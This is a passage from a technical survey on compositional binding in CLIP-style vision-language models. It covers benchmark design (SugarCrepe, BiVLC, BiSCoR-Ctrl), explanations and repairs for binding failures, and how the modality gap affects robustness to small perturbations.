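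| attribute replaced | 80.0% | 74.0% |
| relation replaced | 69.2% | 81.6% |
| objects swapped | 61.4% | 74.4% |
| attributes swapped | 64.0% | 78.4% |
| average | 72.9% | 82.4% |

Incorrect captions made by adding an object or attribute are longer than the correct ones, so a model can use length to tell them apart. A sentence's total log-likelihood falls with every extra word, and the language model LLaMA chose the correct caption for 92% to 94% of these items using that total. When Udandarao and colleagues divided the total by the number of tokens, LLaMA's accuracy on added objects dropped to 16.3%.

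Filtering removes only the cues that the filtering models can detect. The grammar model used to build SugarCrepe averaged 52.7% on the finished benchmark, but two others from the same family averaged 67.8% and 68.5%, and the language model Flan-T5 averaged 79.5%.

SugarCrepe's overall score is also weak evidence of binding. A model can reject a caption with a replaced object by detecting that the new object is absent from the image. Only the swaps, which make up 12% of the items, require it to match the parts correctly.

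### A second image for the second caption

*BiVLC* (Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues, 2024) added pictures to match the wrong captions in SugarCrepe. An image generator drew four candidates for each caption, and people picked the best or rejected all four. In a second round, people removed items whose generated picture also fitted the original caption. The two rounds eliminated 61% of the items and left 2,933. In one remaining item, the original caption describes a motorcycle at a car show, and the altered caption adds balloons floating above it.

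BiVLC uses the group score, so a model that always prefers the more plausible caption fails the item. The less plausible caption is the correct answer for the second image.

On BiVLC, CLIP scored 75.8% from image to text, 52.4% from text to image and 49.1% on the group score, while people scored 90.4%, 93.0% and 86.8%. NegCLIP scored higher than an ordinary fine-tuned CLIP on SugarCrepe (85.6% to 84.7%) but lower on BiVLC (58.8% to 61.0%).

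BiVLC has weaknesses of its own. Swaps are still only 12% of the items, about 360. The added images and altered captions are machine-generated, so a model that could tell them from the real photographs and original captions could pair them correctly and pass even the group test. Miranda and colleagues tested this and found that telling real from synthetic was not enough to do well. The original photographs and captions also come from COCO, which many researchers use to fine-tune the models they test.

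### BiSCoR-Ctrl

In April 2026, the same group introduced a benchmark that consists entirely of swaps. Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models*, describe how a program builds each item of BiSCoR-Ctrl:

1. It takes a scene of simple 3D shapes from CLEVR, an existing synthetic dataset, and selects two objects, or several for items about quantity.
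2. It fills in a caption template, giving for example "A large cube and a small cylinder".
3. It swaps the attributes, giving "A small cube and a large cylinder".
4. It renders the scene again with only that swap, keeping the layout and rendering conditions the same.

The test set has 1,000 items for each of colour, size, material and quantity. Both images come from the same renderer and both captions from the same template, so style no longer distinguishes the original from the altered version. The scenes also look very different from the web photographs CLIP learned from.

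CLIP's group score is 1.4%. By type of change, it is 1.5% for colour, 0.2% for size, 0.7% for material and 3.3% for quantity. Newer dual encoders, including SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder, score between 3.8% and 8.5%, also well below chance.

A model can still score low here for reasons other than poor binding. It may be unable to count the objects, or to tell whether a shape is small or just far away. Testing the same attributes on single objects would help separate these failures from binding failures.

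### How a model can score below chance

A model that assigned scores at random would get 16.7%, so CLIP is doing something more systematic. Suppose its score were only an image term plus a caption term:

*s*(*I*, *C*) = *f*(*I*) + *g*(*C*)

Some images would then score highly with any caption, and some captions with any image. Choosing the right caption requires *g*(*C*₁) > *g*(*C*₂) for image 1 and *g*(*C*₂) > *g*(*C*₁) for image 2. Both can't be true, so the model fails every item and its group score is zero. The text-to-image conditions contradict each other in the same way. On ARO, the same model could do very well if *g* were high for plausible captions.

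Real scores also depend on how well the particular image and caption fit together. Any four scores can be written as

*s*₁₁ = *m* + *a* + *b* + *d*    *s*₁₂ = *m* + *a* − *b* − *d*
*s*₂₁ = *m* − *a* + *b* − *d*    *s*₂₂ = *m* − *a* − *b* + *d*

where *m* is the average, *a* is the preference for image 1 whatever the caption, *b* is the preference for caption 1 whatever the image, and *d* is the preference for the correct pairings. An item passes from image to text if *d* > |*b*|, and from text to image if *d* > |*a*|. To pass the group test, *d* must exceed both. With random scores, *d* is the largest of the three in size a third of the time and positive half the time, which again gives one in six.

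For example, let *m* = 0.300, *a* = 0.010, *b* = 0.004 and *d* = 0.001. The correct pairings score 0.315 and 0.287, and the wrong ones score 0.305 and 0.293. Both images score higher with caption 1 and both captions score higher with image 1, so the item fails in both directions, even though the correct pairings have the higher total.

A dual encoder is especially prone to this when the two versions are very similar. With image vectors *u* and text vectors *v*,

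*d* = (*u*₁ − *u*₂) · (*v*₁ − *v*₂)/4  and  *a* = (*u*₁ − *u*₂) · (*v*₁ + *v*₂)/4

Two nearly identical images have a short difference vector, and so do two nearly identical captions. The formula for *d* multiplies these two short vectors, while the formula for *a* multiplies a short vector by a long one. If both differences have length 0.2, *d* can be at most 0.01, but *a* can reach almost 0.1. On a tightly controlled benchmark, a slight preference for one image can therefore easily outweigh the binding signal.

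CLIP's results fit this account. On the BiSCoR-Ctrl development items that swap colours, it passes 12.8% from image to text and 5.3% from text to image, where chance is 25% for each. Most models had a group score of zero on Winoground items whose two photographs come from the same series. Thrush and colleagues took this to mean that the models always chose the same image or the same caption.

Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, argue that the group score therefore understates models' ability. They count an item as correct if *s*₁₁ + *s*₂₂ > *s*₁₂ + *s*₂₁. The image and caption preferences cancel in these sums, so the condition reduces to *d* > 0, and chance is 50%. A base-sized SigLIP scores 67% on Winoground by this measure, compared with a group score of 10.25%. Most of the difference comes from the easier criterion, but 67% is still clearly above chance, so SigLIP's vectors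 carry some information about which caption belongs to which image.

The group score is closer to the situation of someone searching a photo library, who types one query and has no second caption to cancel the model's preference for certain images. The sign of *d* is better for finding out whether the information exists at all.

### Binding in combinations held out of training

These benchmarks don't control which combinations a model saw in training. *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* controls this for fine-tuned models, using three shapes and eight colours. The training set has 14 of the 24 combinations, including spheres in all eight colours. The validation set has two more, and the test set has the other eight, such as red cube and yellow cylinder. Each picture comes with five possible labels.

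| Scene | CLIP, training set | CLIP, held out | Fine-tuned, training set | Fine-tuned, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one object | 94.2% | 92.4% | 99.0% | 78.5% |
| two objects | 27.0% | 31.4% | 86.9% | 0.25% |
| two objects and a relation | 26.8% | 0.0% | 49.6% | 0.0% |

Fine-tuning taught the model to label the two-object training scenes, but it almost never labelled the held-out ones correctly. The wrong labels offered as options help explain why. For a red cube beside a yellow cylinder, the swapped labels "red cylinder" and "yellow cube" are both combinations from training, so a model that favours familiar labels will choose one of them. Familiarity is probably not the whole explanation, though. When Lewis and colleagues corrected for this bias in a related method that fine-tunes only the word vectors, accuracy on single held-out objects rose from 88.7% to 96.3%, but accuracy with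 two objects did not improve.

The relational scenes involve left, right, front and behind. The researchers held out scenes with a cylinder in front of a cube, which can also be described as a cube behind a cylinder. For the label "cylinder in front of cube", the wrong answers swap the shapes, reverse the relation, or replace one of the shapes with a sphere. CLIP always chose a label with the right shapes in the wrong arrangement. Exactly half of these errors swapped the shapes, and the other half reversed the relation.

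A model that gave every picture the same phrase, such as "cube in front of cylinder", would produce this pattern if the two correct labels were equally common, because that phrase reverses the shapes in one correct label and the relation in the other. The score of zero may therefore reflect a fixed bias towards one phrase, which would have been right if the held-out pictures had shown cubes in front of cylinders. Testing both arrangements and using the group score would avoid this ambiguity.

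### A checklist for a binding test

1. **Swap both the images and the captions.** Every caption should be correct for one image and wrong for the other. Report both directions, the group score, and the share of items with *d* > 0.
2. **Run text-only baselines.** Use several language models, one of them fine-tuned on captions from the same source, and also try choosing by caption length. On a test with one image per item, they should all score at chance.
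3. **Make both versions the same way.** Udandarao and colleagues recommend using only real or only generated material. If that isn't possible, check whether a classifier can tell the original images and captions from the altered ones.
4. **Include a set outside the training distribution.** Several methods that raised CLIP's scores on COCO-based tests left it below 2% on BiSCoR-Ctrl.
5. **Report results by type of change.** CLIP scores 76.6% on SugarCrepe if every item counts equally and about 73% if every type does, and both averages hide its 61% to 64% on swaps.
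6. **Test the parts separately.** Show each attribute on a single object, and have people do the full test, so that a low score can't come from an unreadable picture or an ambiguous caption.

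## Why the matching fails and which repairs survive a shift

There are three main explanations for CLIP's poor binding. The encoders may never record which colour belongs to which shape. The image and text encoders may both record it, but in different ways, so that comparing their vectors fails to detect it. Or the design itself, with one vector per input compared by cosine similarity, may be unable to represent pairings at all. Missing information would require new encoders, a mismatch might need only a small correction, and a flaw in the design would mean giving up the single vector.

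### Reading the pairings from one encoder at a time

Most binding tests compare images with captions, so they cannot distinguish a faulty encoder from a faulty comparison. Koishigarina and colleagues tested each encoder alone in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*. They rendered scenes with two coloured shapes and trained linear probes on CLIP's frozen vectors. Each probe predicted the colour of one shape, such as the cube. On new scenes, the probes were right 96% of the time with image vectors and almost always with text vectors. For such scenes, CLIP chose the correct caption over one with the colours swapped 58% of the time, where chance is 50%.

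A probe that detected both colours in the scene and picked one at random as the cube's would be right about 56% of the time, so the roughly 12% expected from picking among all eight colours is too low a baseline. Probes on control encoders, which were trained to identify the colours present without linking them to objects, reached 66% for images and 85% for text, so the image result is the more convincing of the two.

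A second experiment hid one red sphere among green spheres and red cubes. A list of the colours and shapes in the picture can't reveal whether the red sphere is there, because the other objects already include red things and spheres. A linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors still detected the red sphere more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects in the scene, but matching the same pictures with captions stayed at chance.

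CLIP's vectors therefore contain information about binding, but a network can preserve information without having learned to organise it. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) ran similar probes on an untrained image encoder and identified the objects in 71% of two-object scenes, compared with 96% for CLIP. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but it is little evidence that the model stores it in a form that a caption could match.

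### A linear correction

If both encoders record the pairings, a simple map between them might be enough to restore the matching. Koishigarina and colleagues multiplied each text vector *v* by a learned matrix *A* before comparing it with the image vector *u*:

*s* = *u* · (*A v*)

One repair freezes both encoders and trains a matrix contrastively, starting from the identity and using swapped captions as hard negatives. For the larger CLIP model, the matrix has about 590,000 entries, compared with the model's 428 million parameters. Accuracy rose from 58% to 95% on the coloured shapes and from 50% to 94% on pictures of coloured animals. The stored image vectors don't change, so a builder could add this correction to an existing search index.

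On the coloured shapes, the map worked equally well without swapped captions. That dataset has only 192 combinations of two objects, so an ordinary batch often contains a caption and its swapped twin. Natural captions rarely have such twins. When trained on COCO without altered captions, the map scored 64% on ARO's attribute items and 59% on its relation items, about the same as or worse than plain CLIP. Adding altered captions raised these scores to 69% and 82%.

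As with NegCLIP, part of the gain on ARO may come from learning to reject implausible captions. CLIP's image vectors share a common component, and the dot product of this component with *A v* depends only on the caption, so an implausible caption can get a lower score whatever the image shows.

The correction also fails on colour-shape pairs missing from its training data. Koishigarina and colleagues trained it on the dataset from *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?*, which leaves some pairs out of training. On two-object scenes with those pairs, it scored 1.29%, hardly better than the 0.25% of a fully fine-tuned CLIP. After they reshuffled the data so that every pair appeared in training, it scored 94.3%. The correction had learned to match the pairs it was trained on, but not a general rule for combining a colour with a shape.

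It also made CLIP worse at naming single objects. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 56% to 46% with the map trained on COCO, and to 51% with one trained on three million web images.

### The argument that one vector is not enough

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that no correction of this kind can fully succeed. They set out conditions that an ideal space should meet and try to prove that some of them conflict. For binding, the argument has three steps:

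1. A picture of a cube and a sphere should be close to the vectors of both objects and far from those of all others. The best position is the sum of the two object vectors, scaled to length 1.

2. A red cube should still resemble other cubes, while moving closer to the word "red". Its vector is therefore the cube vector plus a small step in the direction of that word:

   *i*(red cube) = (1 − δ) *i*(cube) + *p* *t*(red)

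Here *i* stands for image vectors and *t* for text vectors, δ is a small number, and *p* is the length of the step. If "red" applies to cubes and spheres equally well, *p* is the same for both.

3. Apart from the final scaling, a red cube beside a yellow sphere then has the vector

   (1 − δ)(*i*(cube) + *i*(sphere)) + *p* *t*(red) + *q* *t*(yellow)

   where *q* is the length of the step for yellow. Swapping the colours gives exactly the same expression, so the space cannot distinguish the two scenes.

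The conclusion follows from the assumptions, but the conditions don't require those assumptions. The condition behind step 1 only requires a scene to be closer to the objects it contains than to others. Many positions satisfy this, and the proof uses the one that maximises a particular sum. Step 2 is a bigger problem. A vector that moves closer to "red" needs some component in that direction, but the rest of the change can differ between cubes and spheres, in which case the two scenes get different vectors.

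Kang and colleagues consider this possibility by adding random noise to the step, and report that the two scenes' vectors stay almost parallel. But random noise is a poor substitute for a systematic difference between objects. Almost parallel vectors also still differ slightly, and a search depends on small differences in similarity.

The probe results also contradict the conclusion for CLIP itself. If a scene and its swapped version had the same vector, no probe could identify which object was red, and no matrix could raise accuracy from 58% to 95%. The experiments on colour and shape do not settle Kang and colleagues' separate arguments about spatial relations and negation.

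### How CLIP stores two objects

Uselis and colleagues found that the first step of the impossibility argument describes CLIP fairly well. They estimated a vector for each object, such as a red cube, by averaging the vectors of all scenes that contain it. The vector of a two-object scene is close to the sum of its two object vectors. For images of coloured animals, with a separate vector for each object in each position, these sums explain 84% of the variation between scenes, compared with 53% for an untrained encoder.

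The sums also make it possible to edit a scene by arithmetic. Subtracting one object's vector and adding another's gives a vector close to that of the scene with the first object replaced by the second. The nearest real scene was the intended one essentially every time when the two objects in the original scene differed in both colour and shape, but only 38% of the time when they shared a colour or shape.

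Adding object vectors preserves the pairings as long as the vector for "red cube" differs from the sum of the vectors for "red" and "cube". To test for this difference, the researchers subtracted the average vectors for individual colours and animals from each scene's vector and trained new probes on what was left.

| CLIP's image encoder | Colours and animals recognised | Whole objects recognised |
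|---|---|---|
| original vectors | 94% | 96% |
| colour and animal vectors subtracted | 5% | 85% |
| object vectors subtracted | 2% | 1% |

After the first subtraction, the probes could barely recognise the individual colours and animals, but they still recognised most of the whole objects. The part of the vector left after the subtraction holds the pairing that the impossibility argument leaves out. This part is small, since colours and animals alone explain 71% of the variation. CLIP's 85% should also be compared with the 66% that an untrained encoder scored after the same subtraction. A second set of measurements in the paper's appendix gives CLIP 73% instead of 85%.

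Uselis and colleagues next tested whether the remainder follows a rule. They trained small neural networks to predict CLIP's vector for a scene from a description of its two objects, such as "colour 3, shape 1; colour 5, shape 2", then tested them on scenes made only of objects the networks had not seen. The best predictions for image vectors gave the right colours and shapes 97% of the time, but the right objects only 17% of the time. Predictions for text vectors gave the right objects 21% of the time, and other kinds of predictor did no better.

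CLIP thus seems to have a separate code for each familiar object, and little of it carries over to new ones. If the image encoder and the text encoder use different codes, a map that translates "red cube" and "yellow sphere" correctly need not work for "yellow cube", which would explain why the linear correction failed on new pairs. Another reading is possible, because the picture collections contain at most 96 kinds of object and a predictor might need more examples to find a rule.

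### Why products keep what sums lose

A rule for binding must give "red cube" a vector that depends on the combination, and must also work for combinations that the model has never seen. Multiplication can do both. Suppose a model uses these vectors (the numbers are invented):

- red = (1, 1, −1)
- yellow = (1, −1, 1)
- cube = (1, 2, 1)
- sphere = (−1, −2, 1)

Adding all four gives (2, 0, 2), whichever colour belongs to which shape. Now multiply each colour by its shape, number by number, and add the results for the two objects:

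| Scene | First object | Second object | Sum of the products |
|---|---|---|---|
| red cube, yellow sphere | (1, 2, −1) | (−1, 2, 1) | (0, 4, 0) |
| yellow cube, red sphere | (1, −2, 1) | (−1, −2, −1) | (0, −4, 0) |

The scenes now have different vectors. The product for "red cube", (1, 2, −1), has a dot product of 8 with the first scene and −8 with the second. If the text encoder multiplies the same way, it can compute the vector for "red cube" from "red" and "cube" alone, and that vector will match the image even if no red cube appeared in either encoder's training data.

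All the multiplication happens inside the encoders, so the model still produces one vector per input and compares vectors by cosine similarity. An encoder can add the products to the plain sum so that the vector also represents the individual colours and shapes.

### Training encoders that bind

To see whether training can produce such a rule, Uselis and colleagues trained pairs of transformers from scratch, with about 20 million parameters each. One encoded scenes of up to two objects, and the other encoded queries for a single object or property. In the main experiments, both received lists of symbols instead of pictures and captions. They kept some objects out of training entirely and tested the models on scenes made only of those objects. For each scene, the model had to rank the objects present above objects formed by swapping their properties.

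With few training objects, the models recognised individual properties but not whole objects. They recognised unseen objects almost perfectly once they were trained on about half of the possible objects when there were 400, or about 30% to 40% when there were 2,500 or more. With 125,000 possible objects, raising the share used for training from 30% to 40% took accuracy from below chance to nearly perfect.

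Small networks could predict the successful models' vectors for unseen objects, but had failed to do so for CLIP. A simple formula that added and multiplied properties could recover the objects, but one that only added them could not. Across about 500 trained models, those that recognised unseen objects best also tended to fit the multiplicative formula best. The same formula recovered almost no whole objects from CLIP or DINOv2.

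A version with pictures, in which each object was a coloured square with a coloured border, gave similar results. The rule still held with visual noise and overlapping objects.

These experiments refute the claim that a dual encoder with one vector per input cannot bind. *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (2026) reaches the same conclusion mathematically. Its conditions for binding can be met with as few as two dimensions for each basic element of a scene, so there is no general theorem that dual encoders must fail. It also proves a limit on binding that is nested inside other binding. The impossibility argument still applies when each attribute adds the same vector to every object, an arrangement that a trained encoder may come close to but doesn't have to.

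It is less clear whether web training could produce encoders that bind. The from-scratch models trained on swapped objects as hard negatives, so binding lowered their loss at every step. *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* calculates that this reduction in loss almost vanishes at web scale, which fits the earlier estimate of how rarely a batch contains a caption's swapped version. Web data also lacks many combinations of adjective and noun. Nobody has yet shown that adding enough combinations and swaps would produce the same rule in a model trained on natural photographs.

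### Hard negatives under a shift

The obvious remedy is to fine-tune CLIP with hard negatives, as NegCLIP does. Miranda and colleagues compared this with other repairs on BiSCoR-Ctrl, which uses rendered shapes, and on SugarCrepe and BiVLC, which, like the training data, derive from COCO.

They fine-tuned the whole of CLIP either on COCO's ordinary captions or on a version with machine-made wrong captions and matching pictures. They also left CLIP frozen and trained a small transformer, with four layers and 13.3 million parameters (about 9% of CLIP's size), to score each image-caption pair. One version of the transformer received the vector of every image patch and every word, while the other received only the single image vector and the single text vector.

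| Version of CLIP | Hard negatives | SugarCrepe | BiVLC | BiSCoR-Ctrl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| as released | no | 73.0% | 36.8% | 1.4% |
| fine-tuned | no | 81.0% | 47.5% | 1.4% |
| fine-tuned | yes | 85.5% | 57.5% | 1.9% |
| NegCLIP | yes | 83.6% | 44.9% | 1.8% |
| transformer on single vectors | no | 73.2% | 38.4% | 1.2% |
| transformer on single vectors | yes | 82.2% | 49.0% | 1.2% |
| transformer on patches and words | no | 80.9% | 45.7% | 15.1% |
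| transformer on patches and words | yes | 86.3% | 61.3% | 13.2% |

The SugarCrepe column gives accuracy and the other two give group scores. Each type of change counts equally, so CLIP's BiVLC score is lower here than when every item counts equally.

Fine-tuning with hard negatives raised the score on SugarCrepe by 12.5 points but on BiSCoR-Ctrl by only half a point. A builder who tested only on COCO-based benchmarks such as SugarCrepe would think the repair had largely worked. Four other methods that change CLIP's training, including TripletCLIP and FineCLIP, also scored below 2% on BiSCoR-Ctrl. *BindCLIP* (2026) notes that training with hard negatives can overfit to the negatives it uses. A model may learn to recognise typical alterations of COCO captions, which does not help with a caption like "A large cube and a small cylinder".

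Hard negatives also slightly reduced the small transformer's score on BiSCoR-Ctrl, although they helped on the other tests. With Perception Encoder in place of CLIP, adding hard negatives lowered the transformer's BiSCoR-Ctrl score from 30.0% to 24.0%. Miranda and colleagues suggest that noisy machine-made examples encourage shortcuts.

The control version, which uses single vectors, has the same layers as the version with patches and words but gains nothing on BiSCoR-Ctrl, so extra trainable parameters are not enough. A linear map did restore matching on coloured shapes, but it had trained on scenes like those in its test, while the small single-vector transformer had to transfer from COCO to rendered shapes. If CLIP has separate codes for familiar objects instead of a general rule, one would expect the map to succeed and this transformer to fail.

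### Matching regions with phrases

Miranda and colleagues also tried a repair that needs no training. A program cuts the picture into as many as 270 overlapping crops of various sizes and splits the caption into phrases, such as "black cat" and "white dog", while also keeping the whole caption. CLIP encodes every crop and phrase separately. Each phrase is matched with its most similar crop, and the final score is the average of these best similarities:

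*S*(*I*, *T*) = (1/*M*) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(*u*ᵢ, *v*ⱼ)

Here *u*ᵢ are the vectors of the crops and *v*ⱼ are the vectors of the *M* pieces of text. On BiSCoR-Ctrl, this method raised CLIP's group score from 1.4% to 24.9% and the largest SigLIP 2's from 4.8% to 56.4%. Phrases from an ordinary grammar program worked about as well as phrases taken from the scene descriptions.

Splitting only the caption would not be enough. *ABE-CLIP* (2025) points out that separating an attribute from its object discards the pairing, while keeping them together in a phrase still leaves CLIP to match that phrase with a picture of several objects. Cropping the image avoids this binding problem by turning one scene into many simpler pictures, such as one that shows only a black cat. It doesn't show that CLIP's vector for the whole scene contains usable pairings.

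The results by type of change show how far each repair goes (chance is 16.7%).

| Model and repair | Colour | Size | Material | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 1.5% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 3.3% |
| CLIP, regions and phrases | 76.5% | 4.7% | 15.7% | 2.5% |
| CLIP, small transformer | 49.5% | 1.6% | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| Perception Encoder | 5.9% | 10.9% | 7.7% | 9.4% |
| Perception Encoder, regions and phrases | 91.3% | 16.9% | 55.5% | 15.3% |
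| Perception Encoder, small transformer | 72.4% | 19.8% | 15.8% | 12.1% |

(The transformers in this table trained on ordinary COCO captions, without hard negatives.)

With CLIP, the small transformer scores 15.1% overall, slightly below chance, and nearly all of its improvement comes from colour. With Perception Encoder, colour is again the only type on which the transformer is far above chance. Perception Encoder got 55.5% of the material items right with regions and phrases, so poor vision doesn't entirely explain the transformer's failure on material. COCO captions may not mention materials often enough for the transformer to learn to match them.

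Size is difficult for region matching because the program enlarges every crop to the same input size, so a small cube and a large one can end up looking alike. Quantity is also difficult, because a crop of one object doesn't show how many others there are.

Miranda and colleagues conclude that matching fails mainly because it compares single vectors, not because of what the encoders represent. Their best evidence is that fine-tuning and the small transformer used the same COCO captions, but only the transformer raised scores on BiSCoR-Ctrl. The encoder still matters a lot, since the same transformer scored twice as high with Perception Encoder as with CLIP. The transformer may also work out the pairings itself from patches that each show part of one object.

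Kang and colleagues use a similar repair, in which a small convolutional network scores a table of the similarities between every image patch and every word. Fixed patterns replace the rows for words such as "above" and "not". On What'sUp, a test of spatial relations where chance is 25%, this raised CLIP's accuracy from 30.5% to 63.7%. Removing the fixed patterns from a version trained on synthetic scenes lowered its accuracy from 62.6% to 48.6%. A network that scored only the single image and text vectors stayed at chance.

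The gains from this kind of scorer were smaller on more natural language. Accuracy on SugarCrepe's swapped objects rose only from 60.2% to 63.8%, even after a language model had simplified the captions. The repair also reduced accuracy at naming flower species from 67.7% to 43.7%. Anyone choosing such a scorer therefore needs to test ordinary recognition as well as binding.

### What the repairs cost

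The linear correction keeps plain CLIP's search over stored vectors, which takes little computation, but it didn't work for new pairs. Region matching keeps part of this computational advantage because a program can encode the crops in advance. For a million photographs, though, the program would have to run the image encoder 270 million times and store as many vectors.

The small transformer makes comparison much more computationally intensive because it has to process the image patches and the words of the query together. A program can still store the patch vectors, but for a base-sized CLIP these take up about 74 times as much space as the single image vector. Each photograph-query pair then takes very roughly a billion multiplications, compared with 512 for a dot product.

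A common compromise is to shortlist the best hundred or so photographs using single vectors, then run the slower transformer only on those. This suits binding errors fairly well because plain CLIP gives a picture and its swapped version nearly the same score. Both will usually reach the shortlist, and the transformer only has to rank them correctly.

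## Testing small perturbations and deliberate attacks

Some changes to a model's inputs are too small for a person to notice but still alter its answer. They can happen by accident, such as when a database rounds its stored vectors, or someone can choose them to make the model fail. The effect of accidental changes depends partly on the modality gap between image and text vectors.

### Measuring the modality gap

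Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, defined the gap as the difference between the average image vector and the average text vector:

*g* = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *u*ᵢ − (1/*N*) Σᵢ *v*ᵢ

For CLIP and 5,000 captioned COCO photographs, *g* had a length of 0.82. This is a large separation, because vectors of length 1 can be at most 2 apart. Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Two Effects, One Trigger*, found that two of the vectors' components were enough to tell images from texts perfectly.

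The length of *g* doesn't show whether images are close to their own captions, since shuffling the captions would leave it unchanged. Schrodi and colleagues therefore also use a relative measure, which divides the average distance between matching pairs by the sum of that distance and a measure of the spread within each modality.

### Why training leaves a gap

One explanation for the gap between image and text vectors is initialisation. An untrained network maps all its inputs into a narrow cone. In an untrained ResNet, Liang and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.99 between the vectors of different images. Two encoders with different random weights have different cones, so their vectors start far apart. But when they rotated the text vectors to overlap with the image vectors before training, the gap still grew from 0.04 to 0.75. Without the rotation, it grew from 1.19 to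 1.30. Initialisation therefore affects the size of the gap, but training can create a gap even when the vectors start out overlapping.

Temperature is a second explanation. In *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) trained two image encoders with identical starting weights to match altered copies of the same handwritten digits. At a temperature τ of 0.01, the value CLIP reaches in training, the two sets of vectors moved 0.75 apart. At 0.09 and above, the distance was about 0.07.

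Pairs that the model ranks wrongly cause this. At a low temperature, the loss on such a pair is roughly (*s*(wrong) − *s*(right))/τ. If the wrong caption leads by 0.1 and τ is 0.01, the loss is 10. A model that cannot correct the ranking can still halve this loss by halving the differences between similarities. Packing the texts into a tight cluster some distance from the images shrinks these differences.

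Schrodi and colleagues instead emphasise that captions contain less information than images. An image encoder can't predict which details a caption will include, which limits how closely it can match the caption's vector. In their experiments with artificial digits, the gap shrank as captions described more of each digit's properties. With complete captions, training closed even a large initial gap. On real web data, removing half or three quarters of each caption enlarged the gap.

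Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, dispute this with an example of two images that share one caption. They conclude that the loss is lowest only when all three vectors coincide. But their loss depends only on the difference between the two image-caption distances, so it is equally low whenever both images are the same distance from the caption. The example therefore doesn't rule out a gap.

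The three explanations are compatible. Sparse captions make some wrong rankings unavoidable, a low temperature increases their penalty in the loss, and the initial separation creates a gap that training can preserve. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Yi, Douady and Chen, 2025) proposes a fourth cause, that the vectors of each modality collapse into a different lower-dimensional part of the space. In small simulations by Chowers and colleagues, a gap appeared without such a collapse, and an initial collapse didn't always leave a gap.

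### When the gap becomes a constant

Chowers and colleagues show how training can leave every image separated from its caption by the same vector. Their argument starts with image and text embeddings in two tight clusters that are far apart, like the cones that untrained encoders produce.

1. A text that is slightly closer to the images than the other texts gets a larger softmax share from nearly every image. The loss pushes it back, and pulls texts on the far side forward. The spread of each cluster along the gap direction therefore shrinks.

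2. Suppose that all images eventually have the coordinate *a* in this direction and all texts have the coordinate *b*. The remaining force on text *i* along the gap is proportional to (*a* − *b*)(1 − *S*ᵢ), where *S*ᵢ is the total softmax share that the images give to this text.

3. If every *S*ᵢ is 1, the force is zero and the gap stops changing. Training can still align the pairs in all other directions. The gap vector ends up the same for every pair, and orthogonal to the differences among images and among texts.

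The third step requires the rows and columns of the softmax table both to sum to 1 for the rest of training. In the simulations, this was approximately true late in training but not at the start. The simulations also moved the vectors directly instead of training encoders, and in them the gap closed at high temperatures. In released models, the measured gap is nearly, but not exactly, orthogonal.

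### Why a smaller gap means fewer flips

Suppose the horizontal axis represents meaning and the vertical axis represents modality. The caption "dog" is at (1, 0), the caption "frog" is at (−1, 0), and a photograph of a dog is at (0.6, 2). (The numbers are invented, and the vectors don't have length 1.) The squared distance from the photograph is 4.16 to "dog" and 6.56 to "frog", so the model labels the photograph "dog".

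If a small error moves "dog" down to (1, −0.4) and "frog" up to (−1, 0.4), the squared distances become 5.92 and 5.12, and the answer changes to "frog". If we first move both captions up by 2, which closes the gap, the same error gives squared distances of 0.32 and 2.72, so the answer stays "dog".

Closing the gap doesn't affect the answer when there is no error, because it lowers both squared distances by 4. With an error, the model is right as long as

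(*w* + *η*) · *y* > 0

where *w* is the "dog" vector minus the "frog" vector, *η* is the error in that difference, and *y* is the photograph's position relative to the midpoint of the captions. Closing the gap leaves *w* · *y* at 1.2 but shortens *y*, so the error term *η* · *y* varies less. If each caption coordinate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 0.3, and we keep the midpoint fixed, the chance of a flip is as follows:

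| Vertical gap | Length of *y* | Chance of a flip |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.09 | 8.8% |
| 1 | 1.17 | 0.8% |
| 0 | 0.60 | about one in a million |

Chowers and colleagues' correction applies this idea to a trained model. A program finds the main directions *V* in which the text vectors vary, and removes the part of the gap that lies along them:

*g*′ = *g* − *VV*ᵀ*g*

It then moves all the text vectors towards the images by *g*′. This needs no training, and the nearest caption to each image stays the same. (For a search that retrieves images, the program moves the image vectors instead.)

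Chowers and colleagues added random noise to the text vectors 100 times and counted how often the nearest text stayed the same. Closing the gap raised this share for several models, in both classification and question answering, without reducing ordinary accuracy. It also helped when they rounded the vectors to save space.

If the gap lies largely along directions in which texts vary, *g*′ is short and the correction has little effect. A looser version ignores the directions in which texts vary least. On ImageNet and COCO, it raised the share of unchanged answers by up to about 10% and lowered accuracy by less than 1%.

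Rewording captions is a more realistic disturbance, and changing the template around a class name can reduce such models' accuracy by more than 6%. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because rewording moves text vectors mostly in directions other than the gap. Closing the gap still improved accuracy in a question-answering test with reworded answers, but the test also replaced the wrong answers with random ones, so it measured more than the effect of rewording.

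### Why earlier attempts to close the gap hurt

Earlier work had found little benefit in closing the gap after training. Liang and colleagues shifted CLIP's vectors to widen or narrow the gap, with small, mixed effects. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was highest with a larger gap (90.8%, up from 90.1%), while accuracy on EuroSAT's satellite images was highest with a smaller one (56.5%, up from 54.1%). When Schrodi and colleagues deleted the components that contributed most to the gap, accuracy fell sharply and only partly recovered as they deleted more.

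These results are largely compatible with those of Chowers and colleagues, because "closing the gap" can refer to several operations. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (Sharma and Saxena, 2026) compares four of these operations on CLIP and SigLIP. The table gives changes in points on a scale of 0 to 100. Retrieval is the average of recall at ranks 1, 5 and 10, and mixed search is a ranking score for collections that contain both images and texts.

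| Operation | Classification | Retrieval | Mixed search |
|---|---|---|---|
| subtract each modality's average along the gap direction | −2.1 | −6.9 | +13.2 |
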